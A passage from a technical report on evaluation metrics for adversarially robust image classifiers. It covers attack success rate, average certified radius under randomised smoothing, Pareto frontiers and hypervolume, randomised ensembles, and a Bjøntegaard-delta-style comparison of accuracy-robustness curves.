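Many papers make the same division without drawing a curve, by attacking only the inputs that the classifier gets right. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of these inputs that the attack turns into errors. It follows that

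R = A × (1 − ASR)

so 1 − ASR is retained accuracy. *RobustBlack* (2024) prefers ASR to robust accuracy for the same reason that motivates the normalised area.

Attack success rate (ASR) can be measured over all inputs or only over those the classifier gets right without an attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* uses all inputs, which makes ASR equal to 1 − R. For AWP on CIFAR-10, with 85.57% clean accuracy and 54.04% robust accuracy, the ASR is 46.0% over all inputs and 36.8% over the correctly classified ones.

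Restricting the attack in this way also gives each classifier a different set of images, and a less accurate classifier may keep mainly the ones it finds easy. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) avoids this in one experiment by comparing 18 ImageNet models on the 327 images that all of them label correctly. The trends matched those in its main results. In the five-image example, the shared set would be the last three images, on which the two classifiers tie at 58.3%. This removes the second classifier's false advantage but also hides that the original gets one more image right. A shared set leaves out any image that even one model gets wrong, so it can shrink as models are added and tends to contain easy images.

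None of these measures matches the operating points of two methods. In the invented example of two methods with four settings each, retained accuracy fails to favour method 2, although it is the better method:

| | First setting | Second setting | Third setting | Fourth setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1, retained accuracy | **61.9%** | **58.1%** | **52.3%** | 44.4% |
| Method 2, retained accuracy | 61.6% | 58.0% | 52.2% | **44.6%** |

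Method 1 is slightly ahead at three of the four settings. It would still win if researchers tuned both methods to maximise the score, even though such tuning was enough to make the sum and the harmonic mean rank the methods correctly. A fair comparison would compare the methods at equal clean accuracy, but dividing by clean accuracy removes it from the comparison.

### Certified radius and its average

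A certification method proves that no perturbation below some size can change a classifier's answer, whereas an attack can only show that the classifier fails. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) defines an input's certified radius as a proved lower bound on its distance dᵢ, set to zero if the classifier is wrong. The certified accuracy at r is the share of inputs whose certified radius is at least r. Plotting certified accuracy against r gives a curve that lies on or below the true accuracy–perturbation curve.

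For large networks, the usual method is randomised smoothing. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, asks a base network to label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability of that label. If the label is correct and p_A exceeds one half, the certified radius in ℓ2 is at least

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 if p_A is 0.9 and 1.16 if it is 0.99.

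Evaluators cannot compute p_A exactly, so they label N noisy copies and use a lower bound that holds with confidence 1 − α. Even if all N copies receive the same label, this bound is only α^(1/N), so N limits the radius. With the usual values, N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the radius is at most about 3.8σ.

The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean certified radius over the test set. It equals the area under the certified-accuracy curve, for the same reason that an ordinary area equals a mean distance. The ART score also uses a measure of this kind. Zhai and colleagues adopted ACR because the certified-accuracy curves of different methods can cross. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, their method MACER certifies 81% of images at radius 0 and 43% at radius 0.75, while SmoothAdv, which uses adversarial training, certifies 74% and 47%. MACER has the higher ACR, at 0.556 compared with 0.538.

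### The case against the average

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using ACR. They surveyed 13 papers on randomised smoothing from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Of the ten that claimed state-of-the-art results, seven relied on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

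They begin with a proof that a trivial classifier can reach any ACR. If a classifier always predicts the most common of K classes, it is right on at least 1/K of the inputs, and noise never changes its answer. Each of those inputs therefore reaches the ceiling, so that

ACR ≥ (σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

The right-hand side grows without limit as N increases. To exceed a chosen value M, N must be larger than ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ). (The published proof has this fraction upside down, but the theorem is correct.)

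The trivial classifier's score grows extremely slowly with N, the number of noisy copies per image. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes and σ = 1, it scores about 0.38 at the usual N, below the 0.534 of even the simplest training method in the paper. It would need about 24 million copies per image to reach 0.5, and about 10²⁴ to reach 1. The theorem shows that useless classifiers can in principle get a high ACR, but they are unlikely to top a leaderboard with ten or more classes.

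With two classes the danger is more realistic. Sun and colleagues compare the trivial classifier with one that has p_A = 0.9 on every input, on a balanced dataset with σ = 1:

| Noisy copies per input | Trivial classifier | Classifier with p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | **0.565** | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | **0.756** |
| 200 | **0.913** | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | **1.9** | 1.3 |

The last row follows from the formulas above. The order changes twice as N grows, and beyond 200 copies the trivial classifier stays ahead. The other classifier can't certify a radius above 1.28 with any number of copies, while the trivial one's certified radius keeps growing on the half of the inputs it gets right. A ranking by ACR can therefore depend on how much computing time the evaluator spends on certification. Evaluators have good reason to limit that time, since each input needs so many passes through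 the network. *RRISE* (2026) tries to avoid this computation by training a second model to estimate the radius.

ACR also responds very unevenly to changes in p_A. Improvements below p_A = 0.5 add nothing. Above 0.5, the radius rises at a rate of σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)), where φ is the standard normal density. This rate is about 2.5σ just above 0.5, 37σ at 0.99 and 300σ at 0.999. Raising one input's p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.76σ to its radius, roughly as much as raising another's from 0 to 0.78.

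This steepness alone does not prove that ACR is a bad measure. A user cares about the size of attack the classifier can withstand, and p_A is only a means of calculating it. If a radius of 3σ is worth more to the user than one of 2.3σ, the gain is real. But because ACR is an average, such gains can offset complete failure on other inputs. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition model that has a high ACR but never learns some difficult faces.

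### Leading scores without the hard images

To test whether this bias matters in practice, Sun and colleagues tried to raise ACR by concentrating on easy images. They started from Gaussian training, the simplest method, which trains the base network on noisy copies of the images, and made three changes. After 60 or 70 of 150 epochs, they permanently discarded every training image with p_A below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. They then sampled the remaining images more often if their certified radius was large. Finally, they replaced random noise with noise of the same length that made the network fail, so that it could still learn from images it already labelled correctly almost every time.

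On CIFAR-10, the result had the highest ACR at all three noise levels:

| | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.486 | 0.562 | 0.534 |
| CAT-RS, the best earlier method | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.815 |
| Sun and colleagues | **0.564** | **0.760** | **0.844** |
| Training images kept | 91% | 80% | 58% |

The new method has a clear lead only at σ = 1.0. Over three further runs, it averaged 0.561 at σ = 0.25, slightly below CAT-RS, and 0.759 at σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, it fell short of the best earlier methods, achieving 85% to 97% of their improvement over Gaussian training.

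The certified accuracies at σ = 0.5 show where the area comes from:

| Radius | Gaussian training | CAT-RS | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **68.7** | 62.3 | 59.3 |
| 0.5 | 45.7 | **50.5** | 49.6 |
| 1.0 | 23.7 | 38.5 | **38.9** |
| 1.75 | 4.8 | 20.6 | **23.0** |

The network with the highest ACR is 9.4 percentage points less accurate at radius 0 than one trained with Gaussian training. CAT-RS and the other leading methods in the comparison similarly trade accuracy at radius 0 for a higher ACR.

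However, discarding the hard images may not cause the loss. With that change alone at σ = 0.25 or 0.5, accuracy at radius 0 stayed within half a point of Gaussian training, and certified accuracy rose at every larger radius listed. The altered noise alone lowered accuracy at radius 0 by about 5 points. At σ = 1.0, discarding 42% of the training images did lower accuracy at radius 0, from 51.5% to 46.8%. The experiment shows that a method can lead on ACR without training on the whole dataset, but it is weaker evidence that ignoring hard images causes the high score.

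### Replacements and later practice

Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ, provided every evaluator uses the same N and α. Small values of σ usually do best at small radii and large values at large radii, so choosing σ is itself a trade-off. The resulting curve shows what a training method can do if the user knows the relevant radius in advance, but a single network may not match it at every radius.

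If N and α vary, they recommend publishing the distribution of p_A over the test set, measured with a large N. Readers can then calculate certified accuracy for any other N and α without running the network again. For example, an image needs a p_A of at least 0.81 to be certified at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, N = 100 and α = 0.01. With their network, 31.6% of CIFAR-10 test images meet this threshold, compared with 36.5% certified at the same radius with the usual N and α.

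The proposal drops the single number and returns to a form of dominance. One model is better than another only if, for every threshold from 0.5 to 1, it has the larger share of images with p_A above that threshold. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS beats SmoothMix, another earlier method. Many other pairs, including Gaussian training and the new method, cannot be ranked this way.

ACR was still in use in 2025. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) claims a state-of-the-art ACR of 2.886 on MNIST, though it also lists certified accuracy by radius. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) divides ACR by σ to compare models with different noise levels. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives how much certified accuracy falls on average when the evaluator reduces N, the number of noisy copies. It makes no general claim about the fall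 at a particular radius, because that depends on how p_A is distributed for the model and dataset.

Some work from 2026 reports other summaries, which can have similar faults. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives certified accuracy at two fixed radii and the median certified radius. A few very easy inputs have little effect on a median, but the number of noisy copies, N, can still determine it. For one dataset and model, the median is 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Each is about 1.83σ, almost exactly the largest radius that can be certified with the 200 noisy copies used. Certified accuracy at both fixed radii is 100% at all three noise levels, so the fourfold rise in the median is due almost entirely to the increase in noise.

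*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which predicts angles instead of classes, uses the area under the certified-accuracy curve only to choose σ. It reports accuracy over all inputs separately from accuracy over those with a valid certificate, and abbreviates the former to "ACR", which is unrelated to the average radius. Mean error among certified inputs falls from 3.90° at a radius of 0.15 to 1.94° at 0.25. The paper describes the latter as exceptional precision, but only 5% of inputs are certified at that radius, and they are probably the easiest ones.

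## The frontier of one method and the area under it

A training method can produce many classifiers, depending on its settings. At a fixed perturbation budget, plotting their robust accuracy against their clean accuracy gives a trade-off curve. Scoring the whole curve avoids having to choose one setting for each method. Researchers produce classifiers at several settings, discard the dominated ones and measure the area under the frontier formed by the rest.

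### Tracing the curve

The most direct approach is to train one network for each of several loss weights. *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* minimises

ξ × (adversarial loss) + (1 − ξ) × (clean loss)

for ξ = 0.001, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.999, and joins the resulting points. It avoids 0 and 1 because one loss then drops out of the sum, and training could settle on a network that is needlessly bad by that loss. In its tests on CIFAR-10, deeper and wider networks reached higher clean and robust accuracy, but the trade-off between the two became steeper.

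Any network that minimises such a sum lies on the frontier of the two losses, but a sweep over ξ can miss other frontier points. Suppose three networks have clean and adversarial losses of (0.2, 2.0), (0.5, 1.6) and (0.8, 1.0). None dominates another, but for every ξ, the first or third network has a lower weighted sum than the second. Training also finds only approximate minima, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, so some points from a real sweep may be dominated.

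Nurlanov and colleagues vary the share of clean loss in certified training, which lets them compare methods at equal clean accuracy. At 75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, their method's average certified radius is 18% of the maximum, compared with 9% for their main baseline.

*Tuning for Two Adversaries* varies the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size instead of a loss weight. A genetic algorithm searches for combinations that give both high clean and robust accuracy, trying 100 in five generations of 20. Robust accuracy is the lower of the accuracies under two attacks that don't use the classifier's gradients, so these frontiers are not comparable with ones based on AutoAttack.

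Saving checkpoints during a single training run takes less compute, because each extra point requires only running an attack. However, the curve then contains only the trade-offs that the run happens to pass through.

*MixedNUTS*, which needs no retraining, averages the output probabilities of two classifiers, with weight α on the robust one and 1 − α on the accurate but fragile one. In the worst case, an attacker makes the accurate classifier put all its probability on one wrong class, which adds 1 − α to that class's mixed probability. The mixture still predicts the correct class if the robust classifier gives it a probability more than (1 − α)/α higher than that of any other class. This margin cannot exceed 1, so α must be more than one half for the guarantee to cover any input.

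Robust classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. MixedNUTS exaggerates this difference by transforming the robust classifier's outputs before mixing. The user chooses what share of that classifier's robust accuracy to keep, and a search finds suitable parameters in about ten seconds on a laptop. The search relies on one attack on a sample of images. This attack took about an hour for 1,000 CIFAR-100 images and needn't be repeated for other settings.

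On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, five settings of MixedNUTS gave a better trade-off curve than four TRADES networks. A mixture is larger than either of its parts, but enlarging the TRADES networks to the mixture's size did not improve their results. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS had 7.86 points more clean accuracy and 0.87 points less robust accuracy than the robust classifier it started from.

### Extracting the frontier

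Given a list of operating points, a short procedure finds the Pareto frontier:

1. Sort the points by clean accuracy, highest first. Where two are equal, put the one with higher robust accuracy first.
2. Keep the first point and note its robust accuracy as the best so far.
3. Go down the list. If a point's robust accuracy is higher than the best so far, keep the point and update the best. Otherwise discard it.

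This works because every earlier point has at least as much clean accuracy, so a later point belongs on the frontier only if it is more robust than all of them. From the list (90, 40), (88, 46), (87, 45), (86, 50), (85, 50), (84, 52), the procedure discards (87, 45) and (85, 50). The remaining four are the points for method 1 in the invented example of two methods with four settings each.

The same procedure can be applied to many methods at one setting each to find which of the reported points are worth considering. In Pan and Yao's results on Tiny-ImageNet, for example, SSAT at (59.82, 11.94) eliminates FGSM-PCO at (59.67, 11.24) because it is higher on both measures. The area under such a frontier would score the whole group of methods, so scoring one method requires a frontier made only from its own settings.

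### Choosing between two classifiers at random

An operator who has two classifiers, f and g, can also choose between them at random for each input, using f with probability q and g with probability 1 − q. The expected clean accuracy is then qA(f) + (1 − q)A(g).

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, analyse robust accuracy when the attacker knows both classifiers and q but must commit to a perturbation before the draw. For an input x with label y, the expected accuracy under attack is

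min over δ of { q · 1[f(x + δ) = y] + (1 − q) · 1[g(x + δ) = y] }

This is at least

q · min over δ of 1[f(x + δ) = y] + (1 − q) · min over δ of 1[g(x + δ) = y]

because the attacker must use the same δ against both classifiers in the first expression but may choose a different one for each in the second. Averaging over the inputs gives

R(mixture) ≥ qR(f) + (1 − q)R(g)

On a trade-off plot, the mixture therefore lies on the straight line between the two classifiers or directly above it. How far above depends on the share P of inputs for which the attacker can fool f and can fool g, but not with the same perturbation. On those inputs, the best attack targets whichever classifier is more likely to be drawn, and the other one still answers correctly. It follows that

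R(mixture) = qR(f) + (1 − q)R(g) + P · min(q, 1 − q)

On CIFAR-10, ARREST is at (90.24, 50.20) and S²O, an adversarial training method that also controls the correlations between a network's weights, is at (85.67, 54.10). An even split between them has a clean accuracy of 87.96% and a robust accuracy of at least 52.15%. If P is 2%, robust accuracy is 53.15%, and if P is 6%, it is 55.15%, higher than either classifier's alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that a mixture of two classifiers can be more robust than both only if P exceeds the difference between their robust accuracies, here 3.90 points. An even split is then the most robust choice. They note that P is hard to make large in practice, because a perturbation that fools one classifier often fools others.

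The straight line is easier to establish than any improvement on it, because its position follows from the robust accuracies of the two classifiers and needs no new attack. To show that a mixture lies above the line, an evaluator must attack the mixture itself, and weak attacks have made some randomised defences look much more robust than they were.

The argument also depends on how the system makes the draw. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) requires the draw to be independent of the input, so that no attacker can tamper with it. If an attacker could see the result of the draw before choosing a perturbation, the gain from P would disappear, but the average would still lie on the line.

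Repeated attempts are more damaging. If the system randomly picks a classifier for each submission and the attacker can keep resubmitting images, one image will eventually reach a classifier that it fools. The mixture then resists attack only on inputs where both classifiers do, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.20% in this example. Its clean accuracy is 87.96%, so ARREST alone would dominate it.

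Random draws are also a fairly inefficient way to combine two classifiers. The error rates that *MixedNUTS* reports for CIFAR-100 imply that its robust classifier has about 75% clean and 43% robust accuracy. To match the 7.86 clean points that MixedNUTS gains, random draws would have to use the accurate classifier for at least 32% of inputs, even if that classifier made no mistakes on clean images. If it has almost no robust accuracy, random draws would lose about 14 robust points, compared with 0.87 for MixedNUTS.

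### Staircase or concave hull

A frontier is a set of separate points, and the area under it depends on how they are joined. If users can't choose randomly between classifiers, a user who needs a certain clean accuracy must take the most robust classifier that reaches it. The frontier is then a staircase, flat up to each point and dropping vertically after it.

By choosing randomly between two points, the operator can also reach any point on the straight line between them. The boundary then becomes the concave hull, the lowest curve that passes on or above every point and never bends upwards. One can construct it by removing any frontier point that lies below the line between its neighbours, and repeating until no such point remains.

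Suppose a frontier consists of three classifiers with clean and robust accuracies, in percent, of (84, 52), (86, 47) and (90, 44). On the staircase, a user who needs 86% clean accuracy gets 47% robust accuracy. Using the first classifier for two thirds of inputs and the last for one third gives the same clean accuracy and at least 49.3% robust accuracy, so the middle point is not on the hull.

The hull is appropriate if the operator can deploy the mixture, keep the draw independent of the input and stop attackers from retrying, and if average accuracy is what matters to the user. The staircase is the right boundary for applications that need the same answer every time they receive the same image, and for RobustBench, which excludes classifiers that behave randomly.

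The hull can also be justified without random draws. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* plots classifiers by how often they raise correct and false alarms, and shows that a classifier can have the lowest expected cost only if it lies on the hull. The same reasoning applies to the weighted mean (1 − p)A + pR, where p is the share of inputs that an attacker perturbs. In the example above, (86, 47) does not have the highest weighted mean at any p.

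A user who cares only about the weighted mean can therefore ignore the classifier at (86, 47), but a user with a strict minimum for clean accuracy may still need it. Being able to ignore it does not justify counting the area between the staircase and the hull, because a user can reach the points there only with a random draw.

### The dominated area

The dominated area, or hypervolume, is the area of all the points that are no better than some frontier point on either measure. It needs a lower limit, the reference point (a, r), which is the corner from which the area is measured. With the frontier sorted by increasing clean accuracy and A₀ = a, the staircase area is

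H = Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Aᵢ₋₁)(Rᵢ − r)

Points that do not exceed the reference point on both measures add nothing to the hypervolume, so they must be removed before the calculation. This hypervolume is unrelated to the adversarial hypervolume of Guo and colleagues, whose axes are perturbation size and confidence.

For the two invented methods and a reference of (80, 35), the areas are

- method 1: 4 × 17 + 2 × 15 + 2 × 11 + 2 × 5 = 130
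- method 2: 6 × 18 + 2 × 16 + 2 × 12 + 2 × 6 = 176

The area correctly ranks method 2 higher. A set that dominates another never has a smaller area, because it covers everything the other set covers. If it also covers more of the region beyond the reference point, its area is strictly larger.

The area can also be interpreted as a probability. Suppose a user's minimum requirements for clean and robust accuracy are equally likely to fall anywhere in the rectangle between the reference point and (100, 100). The dominated area divided by the rectangle's area is then the probability that the method has a setting that meets both requirements. For the invented methods, the rectangle has an area of 20 × 65 = 1,300, so method 1 has a suitable setting for 10% of such users and method 2 for 13.5%.

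### How the reference point can reverse a ranking

If a method has only one operating point, its area is the rectangle (A − a)(R − r). From (0, 0) this is A × R, which gives the same ranking as the geometric mean. Other reference points can give a different ranking, as S²O and ARREST show:

| Reference point | S²O (85.67, 54.10) | ARREST (90.24, 50.20) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | **4,635** | 4,530 |
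| (10, 10) | **3,337** | 3,226 |
| (60, 40) | **362** | 308 |
| (80, 40) | 80 | **104** |
| (82, 27) | 99 | **191** |

This is because the reference point determines how much a robust point counts relative to a clean one. One more point of robust accuracy adds A − a to the area, and one more point of clean accuracy adds R − r, so one robust point adds as much area as (A − a)/(R − r) clean points. For S²O this ratio is 1.58 from (0, 0) and 0.40 from (80, 40). ARREST has 1.17 more clean points than S²O for each robust point it lacks, so its area is smaller than S²O's from (0, 0) and larger from (80, 40). In general, ARREST has the larger area when 3.90a − 4.57r is greater than 104.7.

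Each reference point in the table has some justification. The origin requires no choice, but it counts requirements that no user would have, such as 20% clean accuracy. It also makes differences look small, because both classifiers' areas include the same rectangle of about 4,300. The point (10, 10) gives the clean and robust accuracy of guessing on CIFAR-10. The point (82, 27) combines the lowest clean and robust accuracies that Bunzel gives for robust CIFAR-10 models in a figure caption, although some of that paper's captions contradict its tables.

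Another drawback of taking the reference point from the worst values in a comparison is that adding a third model can change the order of the other two. If the worst values are 80% clean and 40% robust accuracy, ARREST has the larger area. Adding a model with 60% clean and 45% robust accuracy moves the reference point to (60, 40), and S²O then has the larger area, although neither classifier has changed.

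It is better to set the reference point at the lowest clean and robust accuracies that the intended users would accept. A classifier that falls below either minimum then scores zero, and the area covers only requirements that someone might have. If users have different minimums, reporting the area for several reference points shows whether the ranking depends on which one is used.

### More settings make a larger area

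Adding a setting to a method can increase its area but never reduce it. The TRADES results on CIFAR-10 given earlier show how large the effect can be. These are the areas from (80, 20) for different selections of the loss weight β:

| Values of β | Staircase area | Area under the concave hull |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 88 | 89 |
| 5 and 1 | 183 | 199 |
| 5, 1 and 0.1 | 211 | 266 |
| 5, 4, 1, 0.2 and 0.1 | 246 | 277 |

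The first two rows each use two networks, but the second has twice the area because its settings are further apart. Going from three settings to five increases the staircase area by 17% but the area under the hull by only 4%, because the hull's straight lines already include most of the area between the points. These increases also depend on the reference point. With (0, 0) as the reference, the same two extra settings increase the staircase area by less than 1%.

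A worse method can therefore have a larger area just because researchers tested it at more settings. Measured from (80, 35), method 1 has an area of 130 with all four of its settings. If a paper reports method 2 at only one setting, its area is 108, 128, 120 or 72, depending on the setting. Method 1 has the larger area in every case, even though method 2 is better.

A fair comparison gives each method the same number of settings and chooses them by the same rule. This is harder when some points take more computing time than others. *MixedNUTS* can add a setting in seconds, plus the time to run a new attack, so equal computing time would give it many more points than TRADES. That speed is a real advantage for users, but the area would then reflect how quickly a method produces points as well as its trade-off. Even with equal numbers of points, the methods may cover different ranges of clean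 accuracy, which is one reason to compare them only over a shared interval.

### Areas for fine-tuned networks

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* uses the area under the frontier to compare seven ways of adapting a pre-trained network to a new dataset. The network is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and it was pre-trained on 14 million ImageNet images. Full fine-tuning updates all its weights, and linear probing trains only the final classification layer. BitFit updates only the biases, which are constants added at each layer. LoRA makes compact changes to the attention layers, Adapter and Compacter insert small trainable modules, and IA3 rescales the network's internal signals.

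The study covers 231 fine-tuned models, including some for a separate test on unfamiliar image styles. For adversarial robustness, it uses five datasets and attacks checkpoints with 15-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. It extracts a frontier from the checkpoints for each strategy and dataset, extends the frontier's two endpoints and integrates the enclosed area, apparently from (0, 0). With accuracies as fractions, the areas are:

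| | BitFit | Compacter | LoRA | Adapter | IA3 | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | **0.21** | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.116 |
| CIFAR-100 | **0.10** | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.057 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.33 | **0.34** | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.274 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.14 | **0.15** | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.111 |
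| Stanford Dogs | 0.08 | **0.09** | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.057 |

The percentages in the paper's text do not match this table. Two pairs of datasets appear to have been swapped:

| Best strategy compared with the average | In the text | From the table |
|---|---|---|
| BitFit on CIFAR-10 | +75% | +81.5% |
| BitFit on CIFAR-100 | +81.5% | +75% |
| Compacter on Caltech-256 | +57.5% | +24% |
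| Compacter on Stanford Dogs | +24% | +57.5% |
| Compacter on CUB-200 | +34.6% | +34.6% |

The abstract repeats the figure of 57.5% for Caltech-256, which is more than twice Compacter's actual lead over the average on that dataset. In the text, full fine-tuning is also 20% below the average on CIFAR-100, but in the table it is 30% below.

The paper concludes that BitFit suits simple datasets and Compacter suits complex ones. The evidence for BitFit is strong on the two CIFAR datasets, where its area is at least 40% larger than that of the next best strategy. The evidence for Compacter is weaker, because it leads BitFit by only 0.01 on the other three datasets, the smallest difference visible at two decimal places. BitFit comes first or second on all five, so a user who wanted one strategy for every dataset would choose it. The claim that full fine-tuning underperforms everywhere is also too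 strong, because full fine-tuning beats Adapter, LoRA and linear probing on Caltech-256.

The small perturbation budget limits what we can learn about robust classifiers from these areas. The budget is 1/255, an eighth of RobustBench's usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and none of the networks had adversarial training. Ordinarily trained networks have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, so all the areas would probably be close to zero at that budget. The results show how much resistance to very small perturbations remains after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper leaves combining the strategies with adversarial training to future work, so it does not establish which would then have the best frontier.

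Tracking checkpoints also affects what the area measures. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy typically rose to about 25% at step 400 and then fell to about 10% by the end of training, while clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Checkpoints before the peak are mostly dominated, so the frontier consists mainly of checkpoints from the decline that follows.

Suppose the peak is at (80, 25) and the final checkpoint is at (90, 10). The area from (0, 0) is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.21, and the early checkpoint accounts for 0.20 of it. Someone who trains to the end gets a classifier whose own area is 0.09. A large area may therefore reflect a robustness peak that users benefit from only if they stop training early.

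The timing of the attacks may also inflate the area for some strategies relative to others. The study tests checkpoints every 50 steps up to step 700, every 1,000 steps up to step 3,000 and every 6,000 steps after that. If a strategy's robustness declines after step 700, fewer points record the decline than if it had come earlier, which can lower the strategy's area. The strategies probably change the model at different speeds, since *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* lists learning rates on CIFAR-10 that range from 0.00001 for BitFit to 0.0005 for LoRA.

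## Fitting a curve to each method and integrating the gap

The area under a method's frontier depends on how many settings researchers tried and how wide a range those settings cover. Researchers can instead compare two methods directly by fitting a curve to each method's operating points and averaging the distance between the curves over the range that both methods reach. Video engineers have compared compression software this way since 2001 and have documented many ways it can fail.

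### How video engineers compare codecs

A codec is a program that compresses video and reconstructs it for viewing. It trades bitrate, the number of bits used per second of video, against picture quality. The usual measure of quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses in decibels (dB) how closely the reconstructed picture matches the original. A quantisation setting controls this trade-off, much as β controls the one between accuracy and robustness in TRADES.

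Bjontegaard (2001), in *Calculation of average PSNR differences between RD-curves*, proposed a way to compare two codecs that is now known as the Bjøntegaard delta:

1. Run each codec at four quantisation settings and record the bitrate and PSNR.
2. Take the logarithm of the bitrates.
3. Fit a cubic polynomial through each codec's four points.
4. Integrate the difference between the two curves over the range they share, and divide by the length of that range.

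The logarithm keeps high bitrates from dominating the result. Without it, the range from 1,500 to 2,000 would get four times the weight of the range from 375 to 500, although both are increases of a third.

The curves can be read in two directions, and Barman, Martini and Reznik (2024), in *Bjøntegaard Delta (BD)*, set out the formula for each. Let r be the logarithm of the bitrate to base 10 and D the PSNR. The average quality difference at equal bitrate, or BD-PSNR, is

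BD-PSNR = (1/(r_max − r_min)) ∫ [D₂(r) − D₁(r)] dr

The average rate difference at equal quality, or BD-rate, is

Δr = (1/(D_max − D_min)) ∫ [r₂(D) − r₁(D)] dD

BD-rate = 100 × (10^Δr − 1)%

Each integral runs over the range that both codecs cover. Averaging logarithms gives the geometric mean of the bitrate ratios, as *Preserve to Compress* (2026) points out.

ITU's *Working practices using objective metrics for evaluation of video coding efficiency experiments* (2020) gives an example with the reference software for two video standards, HEVC and its successor VVC:

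| Quantisation setting | HEVC bitrate (kbit/s) | HEVC PSNR (dB) | VVC bitrate (kbit/s) | VVC PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 29,420 | 40.19 | 28,020 | 40.38 |
| 27 | 8,876 | 39.44 | 7,623 | 39.70 |
| 32 | 4,565 | 38.42 | 3,662 | 38.86 |
| 37 | 2,551 | 36.90 | 1,979 | 37.54 |

The curves overlap from 37.54 to 40.19 dB. Over that range the BD-rate is about −37%, so VVC needs about 37% fewer bits for the same PSNR. At equal bitrate, its PSNR is about half a decibel higher. ITU notes that engineers usually report the BD-rate because a percentage of bits saved is easier to understand than a fraction of a decibel.

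### The same calculation for classifiers

For two training methods, let x be clean accuracy and let g₁(x) and g₂(x) be curves fitted to their robust accuracies at one perturbation budget. If both methods cover clean accuracies from a to b, the average gain in robust accuracy from method 1 to method 2 is

Δ = (1/(b − a)) ∫ₐᵇ [g₂(x) − g₁(x)] dx

This formula was constructed for this report, as no published work appears to use it for clean and robust accuracy. The most similar metric is ARDist, which *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* modelled on BD-rate, but ARDist measures a point's distance from a single curve fitted to many methods. *SineLoRAΔ* (2025) extends the Bjøntegaard delta to compressed language models, replacing picture quality with average task accuracy.

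The formula has no logarithm because accuracies, unlike bitrates, do not range over several orders of magnitude. Taking the logarithm of the error rate would give the step from 10% to 5% errors the same weight as the step from 20% to 10%. In *The Bjøntegaard Bible*, Herglotz, Och and colleagues (2023) found that such a scale made fitted curves more accurate for quality measures that level off near their maximum, but not for the accuracy of object detectors, which levels off well below 100%. The accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers also tends to level off below 100%, so there is little reason to expect a benefit for them.

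The invented example of two methods with four settings each shows how the calculation works. With u = (x − 84)/2, these curves pass exactly through the points:

g₁ = 52 − u − u² and g₂ = 53 + u − u²

Both methods cover clean accuracies from 86% to 90%, or u from 1 to 3. The gap, g₂ − g₁ = 1 + 2u, rises from 3 points at 86% to 7 points at 90%. On average over this range, method 2 is 5.0 points more robust than method 1 at equal clean accuracy.

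Unlike the hypervolume, Δ needs no reference point, and a method does not automatically score higher for having more settings. If a paper left out method 2's setting at (92, 41), the shared range and Δ would stay the same. But leaving out method 1's setting at (90, 40) would shorten the shared range to 86–88% and lower the average gain to 4.0. Δ is therefore hard to interpret without the range used to compute it.

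The formula also gives every clean accuracy in the range equal weight. Barman and colleagues suggest that streaming companies instead weight each bitrate by how often their networks deliver it. For classifiers, the weights could reflect how many users need each level of clean accuracy. If the weight rose linearly from zero at 86% to its highest value at 90%, the average gain in the example would be 5.7 points.

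### Gain in robustness or gain in clean accuracy

The gap can also be measured horizontally, as the difference in clean accuracy at equal robust accuracy. In the invented example, both methods cover robust accuracies from 41% to 52%. Solving the two equations for x gives a gap in clean accuracy of

2 + √(213 − 4R) − √(209 − 4R)

where R is robust accuracy. The gap is 2.3 points at R = 41 and 3.2 points at R = 52, with an average of about 2.5. Fitting new cubics with robust accuracy as the input gives the same average to two decimal places.

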